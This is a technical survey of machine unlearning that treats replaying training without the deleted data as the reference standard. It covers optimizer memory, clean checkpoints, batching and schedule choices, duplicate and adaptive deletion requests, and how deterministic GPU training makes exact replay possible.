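# Replaying training without the deleted data as the reference standard for machine unlearning

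## Background: how training uses data and what deletion asks for

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. The ideal result is the model its developers would have obtained without those data. They can produce it by retraining without the data, either from the beginning or from a state saved before they first used the data. Researchers use the retrained model as the standard for judging faster methods. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) named the task and tested its own method on a recommendation engine, a spam filter and two malware detectors. Researchers now study unlearning in language models with billions of parameters.

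### How training uses data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters (also called weights). Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps. At each step the training program runs some examples through the network, and a loss function turns each prediction into a number that grows with the error. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction. Write w_t for the parameters before step t, g_t for the gradient and η_t for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The simplest update rule is then

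w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t · g_t

Programs usually compute g_t on a minibatch, a small group of examples (32, say), by adding up or averaging the gradients of its members. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and most programs reshuffle the examples before each one. The learning rate follows a schedule, which commonly raises it over the first steps and then lowers it towards zero. A pseudo-random number generator supplies the starting values and the shuffles, and a single number, the random seed, determines its output.

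Training uses each example once per epoch, so the same example can be used many times. Each recorded use, such as the use of example 17 at step 4,000, is an event, and the sequence of events is the model's history. Deleting an example from the history means deleting all of its events.

Most optimizers, the programs that carry out the updates, also have a memory of earlier steps. With momentum, the optimizer keeps a running sum of gradients and moves along that sum instead of along the newest gradient alone:

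m_{t+1} = β · m_t + g_t,  w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t · m_{t+1}

At the common setting β = 0.9, a gradient still has about 35% of its original weight in the sum ten steps later. Adam, an optimizer that developers often use for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, called moments, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which evens out the step sizes between parameters with large and small gradients. At the usual setting of 0.999, a squared gradient still has about 37% of its original weight in the second average after a thousand steps.

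The parameters alone do not determine what training will do next. *Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) makes this point about optimizers in general, noting that a model's predictions do not capture the optimizer's momentum and other memory. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) notes that two learners with equal parameters but different Adam moments may become different models. The learner state is everything that determines the next update, chiefly the parameters and the optimizer's memory. A checkpoint is a learner state saved during training. A file that holds only the parameters is enough to run a model, but not to resume its training as if it had never been interrupted.

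### Why the effect outlasts the record

Erasing a record from the stored dataset does not change the parameters of a network already trained on it. Training on each record slightly adjusts parameters that all the other records also affect. Unlike a database, the network therefore has no separate row to delete for each record.

A one-parameter model is enough to show the difficulty. Let w start at 0, let the loss on a number z be ½(w − z)², and let the learning rate be 0.5. The gradient is w − z, so each step moves w halfway towards the current number. The history consists of three events, which use the numbers 4, 10 and 2 in that order. The person who supplied the 10 then asks for its deletion.

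| Event | Step in the full history | w afterwards | Step without the 10 | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| 10 | +4 | 6 | none | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Training without the 10 ends at w = 2, while the trained model is at w = 4. Subtracting the +4 step that the 10 caused does not fix this, because it gives w = 0. The last step was −2 only because the 10 had already moved w to 6; without the 10, it would have been zero. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence among the main reasons why unlearning is hard, since once a record has contributed to one update, every later update implicitly depends on it.

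In the toy model, a better repair is easy to find. Each later step halves the surplus left by the 10, so the surplus of 4 has shrunk to 2 by the end, and subtracting 2 from the final value of 4 gives the right answer. A neural network has no such constant factor. To a first approximation, each later step multiplies the surplus by a large matrix that depends on the parameters at that step, and those parameters would have been different without the record.

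Some learning algorithms can delete data exactly without retraining. Suppose a program computes the average of 4, 10 and 2 by storing their sum, 16, and their count, 3. To delete the 10, it subtracts 10 from the sum and 1 from the count, which leaves 6 divided by 2, exactly what it would have computed from the other two numbers. Cao and Yang applied this idea to algorithms such as naive Bayes classifiers and k-means clustering, rewriting them so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, after removing one bad sample took more than a day, while updating the sums took less than a second. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that nobody has an efficient training algorithm of this form for deep networks. Gradient training uses the data in sequence, and what it computes from one minibatch depends on all the minibatches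 before it.

### Where the demand comes from

Cao and Yang's first reason for deleting data was privacy. They cited work showing that an attacker with access to a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and with some demographic facts about a patient, could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Their second reason was security. An attacker who plants false samples in the training data of a security detector corrupts the detector, and finding the samples later does not repair it. Their last example was a minor annoyance. A member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner deleted the search from the history.

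In European law, the privacy motive for deletion is backed by Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), which entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions to this right that include freedom of expression, scientific research and the defence of legal claims.

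Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, wrote in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information from the training data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model", even if nobody designed the model to produce it (quoted in Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*). Shrishak's *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025), an expert report that the board commissioned without adopting its views, accordingly divides erasure into two tasks: deleting the personal data used in training, and deleting their influence on the trained model.

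How much a person can demand is disputed. In a legal analysis, Juliussen and colleagues argue that Article 17 supports a request for full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. Graßhoff and colleagues contrast this with guidance from the French regulator, CNIL, which accepts the very high cost of retraining as a reason a company may, in principle, refuse. Neither side disputes that retraining would fulfil a deletion request, and Graßhoff and colleagues report that it is widely considered the most GDPR-compliant method.

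Language models made copyright another reason to request deletion, since they can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. In a report on a roundtable about unlearning, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, cites the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's output of the newspaper's articles. It also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who extracted verbatim training data from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Other requests aim to improve the model. In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) studied systems that judge from video how engaged a person is, and tried to remove people whose ambiguous or badly labelled clips seemed to have made the model worse.

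Hazardous knowledge is a more awkward case because a developer who wants a model to be useless for building a weapon may know which ability to remove but have no list of records to delete. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites WMDP, a benchmark by Li, Pan and colleagues that presents unlearning as a way to reduce malicious use of a model. Abdullah X cites a 2026 argument by Yoon and colleagues that the term "machine unlearning" should be kept for deletions defined by a dataset, and not used for suppressing or editing what a model can do. Retraining without the data is well defined only for dataset-defined deletions, because someone has to specify which training events to leave out.

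### The retrained model as the reference

The data to delete form the forget set, and all the other training data form the retain set. For a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers imagined a model that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some of those people later ask for their pictures to be deleted, and those pictures are the forget set. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) write A(D) for the original model, which a learning algorithm A produces from a dataset D. Their ideal solution to a request to delete S is the reference model A(D \ S), which the same algorithm produces from everything in D except S.

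Exact deletion means producing the reference model or, because training with different random seeds gives slightly different parameters, a model from exactly the same probability distribution as retrained models. The simplest way to do this is to retrain on the retain set, though a developer who plans ahead can reduce the computation needed. Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by voting. A deletion then requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted records. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this saves nothing when the forget set has records in every shard.

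An approximate method alters the trained model to bring it close to the reference model. One such method briefly continues training on the retain set alone. Another takes gradient steps that raise the loss on the forget set. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, observes that the field began with exact solutions and came to favour approximate ones because they require less computation and preserve more of the original model's accuracy. Unlike exact deletion, each approximate method requires a decision about how to measure closeness to the reference model and how close is close enough.

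Retraining without the deleted record is trusted partly because it avoids having to estimate how much that record influenced the model's parameters, which Graßhoff and colleagues note is still an open problem. A record that was never used in training cannot have influenced the result. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore call training from scratch without the record the most convincing option when no earlier state of the model is available, and they describe it as a certificate to the data's owner.

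The reference model also shows how a model should behave after successful deletion. It may still do well on the deleted examples. If a model correctly estimates that a face belongs to a forty-year-old, a model trained without that face may give the same estimate, because it learned from other faces what forty looks like. Vedernikov adds that an update can easily ruin predictions on the forgotten people without bringing the model any closer to the one trained without them. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with one class left out entirely. These models never gave the missing class as an answer, but a simple linear classifier fitted to their internal features recognised pictures of that class 77% of the time. Without the retrained models for comparison,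 anyone who found 77% in an unlearned model might have attributed all of it to traces of the deleted pictures.

Gao and colleagues describe retraining on the retain set as the field's "gold standard". *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses the same phrase because retraining produces the desired behaviour by definition, but it also calls retraining computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the data. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names the need to store the full dataset as the main drawback of retraining from scratch.

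Starting from a saved state can avoid part of the retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that it is hard to take a model trained on a record and recover the model that preceded it, but that a developer who kept a copy of the earlier model doesn't need to. A checkpoint from before the first event that used the forget set is a clean checkpoint, meaning that neither its parameters nor its optimizer memory depends on the deleted data. The developer can load it and rerun the rest of the recorded history, skipping the deleted events. This report calls that procedure counterfactual replay. In the toy example, the clean checkpoint is w = 2, the state after the first event. Skipping the 10 and replaying the final 2 leaves w at 2, the same value that training from scratch on 4 and 2 produces, but takes one step instead of two.

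## Skipping the deleted events: the definition and the choices it leaves open

Stewart defines the counterfactual by editing the history of events that the learner processed. Each event is a triple, e_t = (o_t, i_t, z_t). The event type o_t is either the use of a data item or a request to delete one. The index i_t identifies the item, and z_t contains the item itself, or is empty if the event is a deletion request. The history up to time t is H_t = (e_1, …, e_t).

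Let D be the set of indices to delete. The edited history consists of the events in H_t whose index is not in D, in their original order. A deletion request carries the index of the item it concerns, so the edited history omits both the item's data and the request to delete it.

Write θ_t for the learner state after event t (the parameters together with the optimizer's memory) and Φ_t for the update rule. Training on the original history follows

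θ_t = Φ_t(θ_{t−1}, e_t)

The counterfactual state is the result of starting at the same θ_0 and applying the same optimizer to the edited history. To compute it, a program goes through the recorded events in order. If an event's index is in D, the program leaves the state unchanged; otherwise it applies the update rule. It must recompute every gradient at the new parameters.

### A worked example

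The earlier one-parameter model has the loss ½(w − a)². Its parameter w starts at 0, and each event moves w halfway towards that event's number a. This time the history is 2, 10, 4, and the request is again to delete the 10.

| Event | w in training | w in counterfactual replay |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 10 | 5.5 | 1 (skipped) |
| a = 4 | 4.75 | 2.5 |

Training ends with w at 4.75, and the replay ends with w at 2.5. As before, subtracting the update that the 10 caused, here 4.5, does not repair the model. It gives 0.25, which is 2.25 too low, while leaving the model alone gives 4.75, which is 2.25 too high. The two errors are equal in size because exactly one event followed the 10 and halved its effect. If two events had followed, only a quarter of the 4.5 would have remained, so the subtraction would have been off by 3.375, compared with 1.125 for leaving the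 model alone.

### Replaying from the start or from a clean checkpoint

Suppose the first deleted event is number k. The original and edited histories are identical before k, so both runs pass through the same states up to θ_{k−1}. Any checkpoint saved by then is unaffected by the deleted data and is also a state of the counterfactual run. A replay from that checkpoint applies the same updates to the same state as a replay from the beginning, so the two reach the same state after every later event, including the last.

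Abdullah X built a system that works this way for language models. It finds the earliest optimizer step that used data from the forget set and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step. Abdullah X also shows by the same kind of induction that the replay doesn't need the deleted text. The program swaps each deleted example for a dummy before it looks anything up in the data store, so the final state is the same whether or not the store still has those rows. Both arguments assume that the update rule always gives the same output for the same input, which takes some care to ensure on real hardware.

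Replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the deleted item was first used. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) applied the same idea earlier, under the name counterfactual SGD, to remove training images that made a classifier worse (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary minibatch training). To save computation, the retraining ran normally for 19 epochs and skipped the harmful images only in the last one. The classifiers then made fewer errors, but this would fall short as deletion because the state at the start of the last epoch already depended on the images. The toy example shows the same kind of error. Skipping the 10 only on the second pass through 2, 10 and 4 ends at about 3.69, while never using it ends at 3.125 and using it on both passes ends at about 5.34.

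The initial state θ_0 may also depend on a deleted passage. Abdullah X's runs continue training models that their developers had already trained on a great deal of text. If that text included the passage, even a replay from the first recorded event would preserve the dependence, because counterfactual replay removes a passage only from the recorded history.

After a replay, the old checkpoints saved later than event k still contain the influence of the deleted data, so restarting from one of them to serve the next request would bring that influence back. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, prove that a method with hidden states of this kind can pass the usual test of deletion at each release of a model and still reveal a deleted record completely over many releases. Abdullah X tested only single deletion requests, so replacing old checkpoints over a series of requests remains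 untested in that system.

### What "the same training without the data" can mean

Stewart's definition suits a learner that processes one item per update. Most training programs process minibatches, so deleting an example usually leaves a gap in a batch instead of removing an update. Suppose a program trained on the batches (A, B), (C, D) and (E, F), and someone asks to delete B. At least three programs could count as the same training without B.

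| Program | What it does | Batches without B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-preserving replay | keeps B's position and fills it with a dummy of zero weight | (A, –), (C, D), (E, F) |
| Filtered replay | drops B's row, so that the batch is smaller | (A), (C, D), (E, F) |
| Repacked retraining | regroups the retained examples into full batches | (A, C), (D, E), (F) |

Repacking changes every batch from the gap onwards, even though only one example was deleted. In the original run, the program computed C's gradient after an update on A and B. In the repacked run, it computes C's gradient together with A's, at the parameters from before that update.

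Choosing a program still leaves several details open, including how to combine the gradients in a batch. Suppose a batch holds two examples with gradients 2 and 6, and we delete the one with gradient 6. If the program averages, the retained example contributed 2/2 = 1 to the original update. After the deletion, it contributes 2 if the program divides by the number of examples still present, or 1 if the program keeps the old batch size as the denominator. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) writes counterfactual SGD with the old denominator. Abdullah X avoids the question by summing the losses without dividing, so a deletion removes one term and leaves the others unchanged.

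The same issue arises without any batches. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear formula by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Relative to the summed errors, the penalty's strength is nλ with n records and (n − 1)λ after one is deleted. Retraining therefore changes a prediction both by removing the record and by slightly weakening the penalty, and Polat and colleagues derive an exact formula that separates the two effects.

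Sometimes a request covers every example in a batch. If the program still carries out that step, an optimizer with memory moves the parameters even without data. In the toy example with momentum added (β = 0.9), w is 1 and the momentum sum is −2 after the first event. If the program skips the second step, the replay ends at 3.4. If it carries out the step with a gradient of zero, the old momentum moves w to 1.9, and the replay ends at 3.76. Abdullah X's models use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter a little at each step. With AdamW, an empty step would change the moments, the step counter and the parameters. Abdullah X chose to skip such steps, but noted that a program could carry them out and that this would define a different target.

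Stewart's definition gives the update rule Φ_t a time index but does not specify whether a retained event keeps its old step number when an earlier event is deleted. This matters when the learning rate changes during training. Suppose the three steps of the toy example (without momentum) had learning rates 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. If the 4 remains the third event, it moves w a quarter of the way toward 4, from 1 to 1.75; if it becomes the second, it moves w halfway, to 2.5. Slot-preserving replay keeps the old step numbers. Repacked retraining assigns new ones and may need fewer steps, so the developer must also decide whether the schedule should end early or fit the shorter run.

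Deleting data can also change the random numbers used later in training. Many programs draw these numbers from one continuous stream, for instance to switch off randomly chosen parts of the network, and one fewer draw would shift all the later ones. Abdullah X's program restarts its random number generators from a recorded seed at every small batch, so that a deletion cannot disturb the draws in other batches.

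Finally, developers often compute something from the data before training starts, such as the average used to rescale each measurement. In experiments on predicting the properties of crystals, Polat and colleagues refitted the model's weights on the retained records but kept the rescaling computed from all the records. They point out that the deleted record therefore still contributes to the result. A stricter counterfactual would recompute the rescaling without the deleted record, which would slightly change the numbers the learner receives for every retained example.

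### How far apart the programs end

These differences might be too small to matter, so Abdullah X tested them on Pythia 160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters, released for research. The run trained the model further on 20,256 short passages derived from Wikipedia articles, in 1,266 optimizer steps, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. Abdullah X made four deletion requests that differed in how many passages they covered and where those passages fell in the run. For each request, all three programs started from the same clean checkpoint and used the same retained passages.

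The table gives the L2 distance of each final model from a separate slot-preserving run, which serves as the reference. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding parameters.

| Deleted passages | Share of steps replayed | Slot-preserving replay | Filtered replay | Repacked retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
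| 203, in the middle | 80.3% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | 40.8% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Of the three programs, only slot-preserving replay matched its reference in every bit. In the two full replays, the other two ended about 3.2 away from it, whether the request covered 20 passages or 1,013. Over 162 million parameters, that distance is a typical difference of about 0.00025 per parameter.

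The most surprising result is for filtered replay of the smallest request. With summed losses, a zero-weight dummy and a missing row both add nothing to the gradient, so the slot-preserving and filtered programs are mathematically equivalent. Their results may still differ on a real processor, because changing a batch's shape can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Removing 20 rows changed the shape of at most 20 of the run's 5,064 small batches. If rounding was the cause, tiny early differences grew over more than a thousand steps into a gap as large as the one from complete repacking. The shorter replays are consistent with this explanation, because differences had less time to grow. But they also covered a part of the run with a lower learning rate, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

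The distances also don't show that the models behave differently. Abdullah X treats them only as proof that the programs are not equivalent, and warns against using them as scores of quality. With only one seed per model, the experiment doesn't measure how far apart two runs of the same program would end if only the seed differed. But the distances matter to anyone who judges a faster method by its distance from "the retrained model". If the evaluator had chosen the slot-preserving model as the reference, a method that reproduced the repacked model perfectly would appear to be off by 3.2.

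Abdullah X does not consider any of the programs the correct one. Slot-preserving replay suits a developer who wants to rebuild a deployed model with only one thing changed. Its weakness is that nobody would have left an empty position for a passage that had never been in the dataset. The resulting model still depends on how many passages were deleted and where they stood, though not on what they contained. The recorded plan also keeps their identifiers as markers, which Abdullah X concedes may conflict with a deletion policy if an identifier reveals who someone is.

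Repacked retraining is closer to what a developer would have done without the passages, but it mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of regrouping everything else, and a different regrouping would have given a different model. If the developer also reshuffles the retained data from the beginning, the batches before the first deletion change too. The new run then no longer passes through the old checkpoints, so replaying from one of them does not give the same model as starting over.

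### Copies of a deleted item

Stewart's definition deletes by index, so two identical passages with different indices are separate items. Polat and colleagues also index their records to keep identical copies distinct. Skipping the events of one copy leaves the events of the other in the history. If the toy history is 2, 10, 4, 10, it ends at 7.375. Deleting only the first 10 gives 6.25 and deleting both gives 2.5, each of which is the exact result for a different deletion request.

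Someone who asks for the deletion of a photograph or a private letter presumably means every copy, so the developer has to search for copies before the replay. A search for identical files would miss some. *Data Duplication* (2025) constructs near-copies that look as different as possible from the original but closely resemble it in a model's internal features.

Related points that are not copies can have a similar effect. Polat and colleagues generated artificial datasets made up of families of similar points, deleted one point, and retrained. They then divided the retrained model's error on the deleted point by its ordinary error on test data. The median ratio was 0.326 when the deleted point had been the only member of its family. With one other family member left in the data, it fell to 0.041, about an eighth of that, and with fifteen left it was 0.020.

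They explain this with a bound. The error on the deleted point is at most the sum of the model's error on the retained neighbour, the change in its prediction between the two points, and the difference between their true values. When all three are small, the model will predict the deleted point well without having trained on it.

### Later events that depend on deleted ones

Editing the history leaves the remaining events as recorded, but in some systems those events would have been different without the deleted data. Suppose the last number in the toy history came from a user whom the system had shown the current value of w. The user saw 5.5 and answered 4. Without the 10, the user would have seen 1 and might have answered 2. In that case, training would have ended at 1.5, but counterfactual replay on the recorded history still ends at 2.5 because it keeps the answer of 4.

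Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, always has this structure. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) gives the example of a shop that recommends products and learns from what customers choose. A customer who later requests deletion has already influenced what the shop recommended to the next customers, and so what they chose. The log of their choices therefore still reflects the deleted customer's influence.

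Nguyen-Tang and Arora solve this in their definition by treating the customers themselves, instead of their recorded choices, as the items in the history. They model a customer z as a tree that specifies a response to every possible sequence of recommendations. The data that the system receives from customer t are then

x_t = EO_t(z_t; w_1, …, w_t)

where w_1 to w_t are the models up to that point and EO, the "environment oracle", stands for the interaction between customer and system. The counterfactual for deleting customer t is a run on the sequence z_1, …, z_{t−1}, z′, z_{t+1}, …, z_T, in which a fixed dummy customer z′ takes the place of the deleted one. They call unlearning exact if its output has the same probability distribution as the output of that run.

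Like the dummies in slot-preserving replay, the dummy keeps the later customers in their old places, so that the learner's counters and running sums stay intact. But the later customers' data change, because in the counterfactual run each customer responds to whatever the changed models recommend.

This is the more faithful account of what would have happened, but it is hard to compute. A log records only the one path that each customer took through the tree, so a full replay needs either a simulator or customers willing to come back. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm usually avoids a full replay by adding random noise to the running sums from which it computes its models. After a deletion request, it corrects the true sums for the switch to the dummy. It then applies a random test to decide whether the old noisy sums can also serve as draws from the corrected distribution. If they pass,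 all the later models and the customers' recorded responses to them are kept. If one fails, the algorithm changes that noisy sum and repeats the interaction from that point. The results cover only problems with a finite list of situations and actions, and extending them to larger problems remains open.

Text generated by a model poses the same difficulty. A developer may train a new model partly on the output of an older one, which may itself have been trained on a document that its owner now wants deleted. Skipping the document's own events and keeping the generated text literally satisfies Stewart's definition, but the document can still indirectly affect the new model's parameters. Dropping the generated text prevents this, but also removes much text unrelated to the document. The developer could instead replay the older model's training without the document and then generate the text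 again, which corresponds to Nguyen-Tang and Arora's treatment of customers.

### Deletion requests made in response to a model

Deletion requests are events too, and people may make them because of what they have seen a model do. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call such requests adaptive in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. In their example, security researchers publish an attack that identifies a certain group of people in the training data, and many members of the group then ask for deletion. In their formal model, an adaptive requester can see everything the developer has published so far before choosing the next request, while a non-adaptive requester fixes the whole sequence in advance.

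They show how much this can matter with an example based on sharding, the method of Bourtoule and colleagues that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. The dataset contains exactly two copies of every record, and the program distributes them at random over three shards. Each model is a lookup table that returns the right label for records in its own shard and a blank answer for all others. The vote is right when the two copies of a record land in different shards, because two of the three models then return the right label. This happens for about two thirds of the records.

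Suppose that people request the deletion of exactly the records that the ensemble classifies correctly. Every remaining record has both its copies in the same shard, so it gets only one correct vote out of three, and the ensemble fails on all of them. Retraining from scratch would randomly assign the remaining copies to shards again and classify about two thirds of the records correctly. The sharded method followed its procedure but produced a model that fresh retraining would almost never produce, because the deletion requests depended on the original random assignment of copies to shards and the method kept using that assignment.

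Counterfactual replay with recorded seeds reuses old random choices in the same way. This is not a fault if the reference is the same program with the same seeds, because replay produces that reference no matter who chose the deletions or why. But if the reference is retraining with new seeds, adaptive requests can make replay produce a result that such retraining typically would not. Gupta and colleagues note that methods avoid this problem if they are deterministic or draw all the random numbers they use after the request.

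The effect also appears with real networks. Gupta and colleagues trained sharded ensembles on three standard collections of small images. They guessed each image's shard by finding the network that was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. With fresh retraining, the networks from those shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time. The measured rate differed from one half clearly enough to rule out perfect deletion. Adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated this particular attack, with some loss of accuracy. The paper's general theorem gives a guarantee if the published outputs reveal little about the random choices, but its constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

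*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes how an ordinary user could come to make an adaptive request. Alice tries a new language model and has no objection to it. Over the following weeks, the developer deletes other people's data, and the updated model begins to reproduce Alice's personal information, so she asks for deletion too. Her request is adaptive because the earlier deletions caused it. Bob deals with a company that collects all its deletion requests first, carries them out together, and then publishes the final model. That model reproduces his information, but by then it is too late for him to object.

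Chourasia and Shah use this kind of dependence to argue that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the model is the sum of the numbers in a dataset, which is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, the owners of all the negative numbers request deletion; otherwise the owners of all the positive numbers do. In the first case only 2 remains, and in the second only −2. Someone who knows how people choose deletions and sees only the retrained model can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, because that record affected which other records remained, even though it was not used in retraining.

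The leak comes from keeping the other requests that the record caused. If the dataset had never contained the −1 or the 1, it would have been {−2, 2} in both cases. Its sum of 0 would have led the owner of the 2 to request deletion, leaving a final model of −2. Chourasia and Shah therefore propose a different standard, which compares the model after deletion with one produced without ever using the deleted record or any request influenced by it.

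That standard protects the record better than retraining does, but it doesn't identify a particular model to aim for. Chourasia and Shah themselves point out that a fixed, untrained model meets it, because such a model reveals nothing about anyone. To replay the history without the influenced requests, a developer would also have to know which requests were influenced, and people seldom say why they want their data deleted.

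## Reproducing a training run exactly

Counterfactual replay identifies a single model only if the update rule always gives the same output for the same input. Fixing the random seeds fixes the starting values, the shuffles and every other deliberate use of randomness, but results on a graphics processor (GPU) can still differ. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's GPUs, treats seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic runs as separate goals and says that seeding adds little overhead.

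### Why two identical runs can differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation in training, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 both times and rounds down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

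A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, so the order of addition can vary from run to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this variation often comes from atomic additions, instructions with which many units add to one shared number in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's engineers gave each group of units its own buffer and added up the buffers in a fixed order. The order can also change if a second run uses a different program (kernel) for the same operation. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues point out in *CertiSum* (2026) that software libraries offer several kernels for the same operation, and that automatic tuners choose among them partly by measuring their speed.

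Moving to other hardware introduces further differences, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to remove one by one in *OPEN-1B*. A processor can compute a × b + c as one instruction and round once, or it can multiply, round, add and round again. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each platform also has its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers.

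Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" to mean getting the same bits on the same machine and "reproducibility" to mean getting them on different hardware as well. Determinism is enough for replay if the developer still has the original kind of machine, but a deletion request may arrive years after training. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, reports a run that moved from an Nvidia A100 to an A10 and back. Resuming from a checkpoint was normally exact to the bit, but not across these two chips. Anyone replaying that run exactly would have to switch hardware at the same two points.

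### How a replayable run works

Before training starts, Abdullah X fixes the whole execution in an immutable plan that lists every microbatch in order. A microbatch is a group of examples that the GPU processes together. The program adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each parameter update. In the run on Pythia 160M described earlier, each microbatch held four passages and each update combined four microbatches. For every microbatch, the plan gives the example identifiers, a random seed, the learning rate, the optimizer step number and a flag that marks the last microbatch before an update.

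During training, the program also writes a 32-byte record of each microbatch to a log.

| Field | Bytes | Use in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the ordered identifiers | 8 | shows which examples the microbatch contained |
| Random seed | 8 | restores the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | sets the step length directly, without the schedule |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | checks that the replay is at the right update |
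| End-of-group flag | 1 | shows when to update the parameters |
| Microbatch length | 2 | restores the size of the microbatch |
| Checksum | 4 | reveals a damaged record |
| Padding | 1 | fills the record up to 32 bytes |

The log contains no text or gradients, and it takes up about 162 kilobytes for the 5,064 microbatches of the Pythia 160M run. It stores lists of identifiers as hashes, which are short fingerprints that can't be directly reversed to recover the data. A separate, access-controlled file, the manifest, therefore links each hash to its list of identifiers. Abdullah X asks production systems to compute the hashes with a secret key, because without one, someone who obtained the log could hash likely lists of identifiers and look for matches.

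With the recorded seeds, deleting a passage doesn't change the random draws in other microbatches. Within a microbatch, the dummy that replaces a deleted passage keeps every array the same size, so the other passages get the same random draws as before and no change in size causes the GPU to switch kernels.

To keep the kernels themselves the same between runs, the program uses the deterministic mode of PyTorch, its training library. In this mode, PyTorch stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. The program also turns off automatic tuning and will not replay if the GPU model or a software version has changed. Abdullah X recommends that developers test the system before relying on it by training for 100 steps twice and comparing the results byte by byte, then replaying 100 steps from a checkpoint without deleting anything.

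Suppose a passage first appears in step 600 of the Pythia 160M run, and its owner asks for its deletion. The developer builds a new data store without the passage's text, labels and metadata. The program checks the plan, the log and the manifest for damage, then loads the checkpoint saved after step 500, the last one from before the model trained on the passage. It then runs the remaining 766 steps of the plan, reading the retained examples from the new store and replacing each deleted example with a zero-weight dummy. It skips any update whose examples are all dummies.

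At the end of each run, the program computes SHA-256 hashes of the parameters and the optimizer state. Changing even one bit of the input almost certainly changes its 256-bit hash, so if two runs end with the same hashes, their final parameters and optimizer states are almost certainly identical.

### The proof of equality

Let S_j be the state of the replay after microbatch j, including any gradients that the program has added up since the last update. Let x_j be the contents of the microbatch after the dummies have gone in, s_j the seed, η_j the learning rate and a_j the flag that triggers an update. One step of the program is then a function

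S_j = F(S_{j−1}, x_j, s_j, η_j, a_j)

Let R_j be the corresponding state of the reference run, which trains with the same dummies. The two runs end in the same state under three assumptions:

1. The starting checkpoint is clean, and the program restores every bit of it.
2. Both runs receive the same inputs, which requires an undamaged plan and a new data store whose retained rows are identical to the old ones.
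3. F is deterministic, so equal inputs give equal outputs.

The first assumption makes the two states equal at the checkpoint. If S_{j−1} = R_{j−1}, the second assumption makes all the inputs to step j equal, and the third then gives S_j = R_j. By induction, the states agree after every microbatch, including the last.

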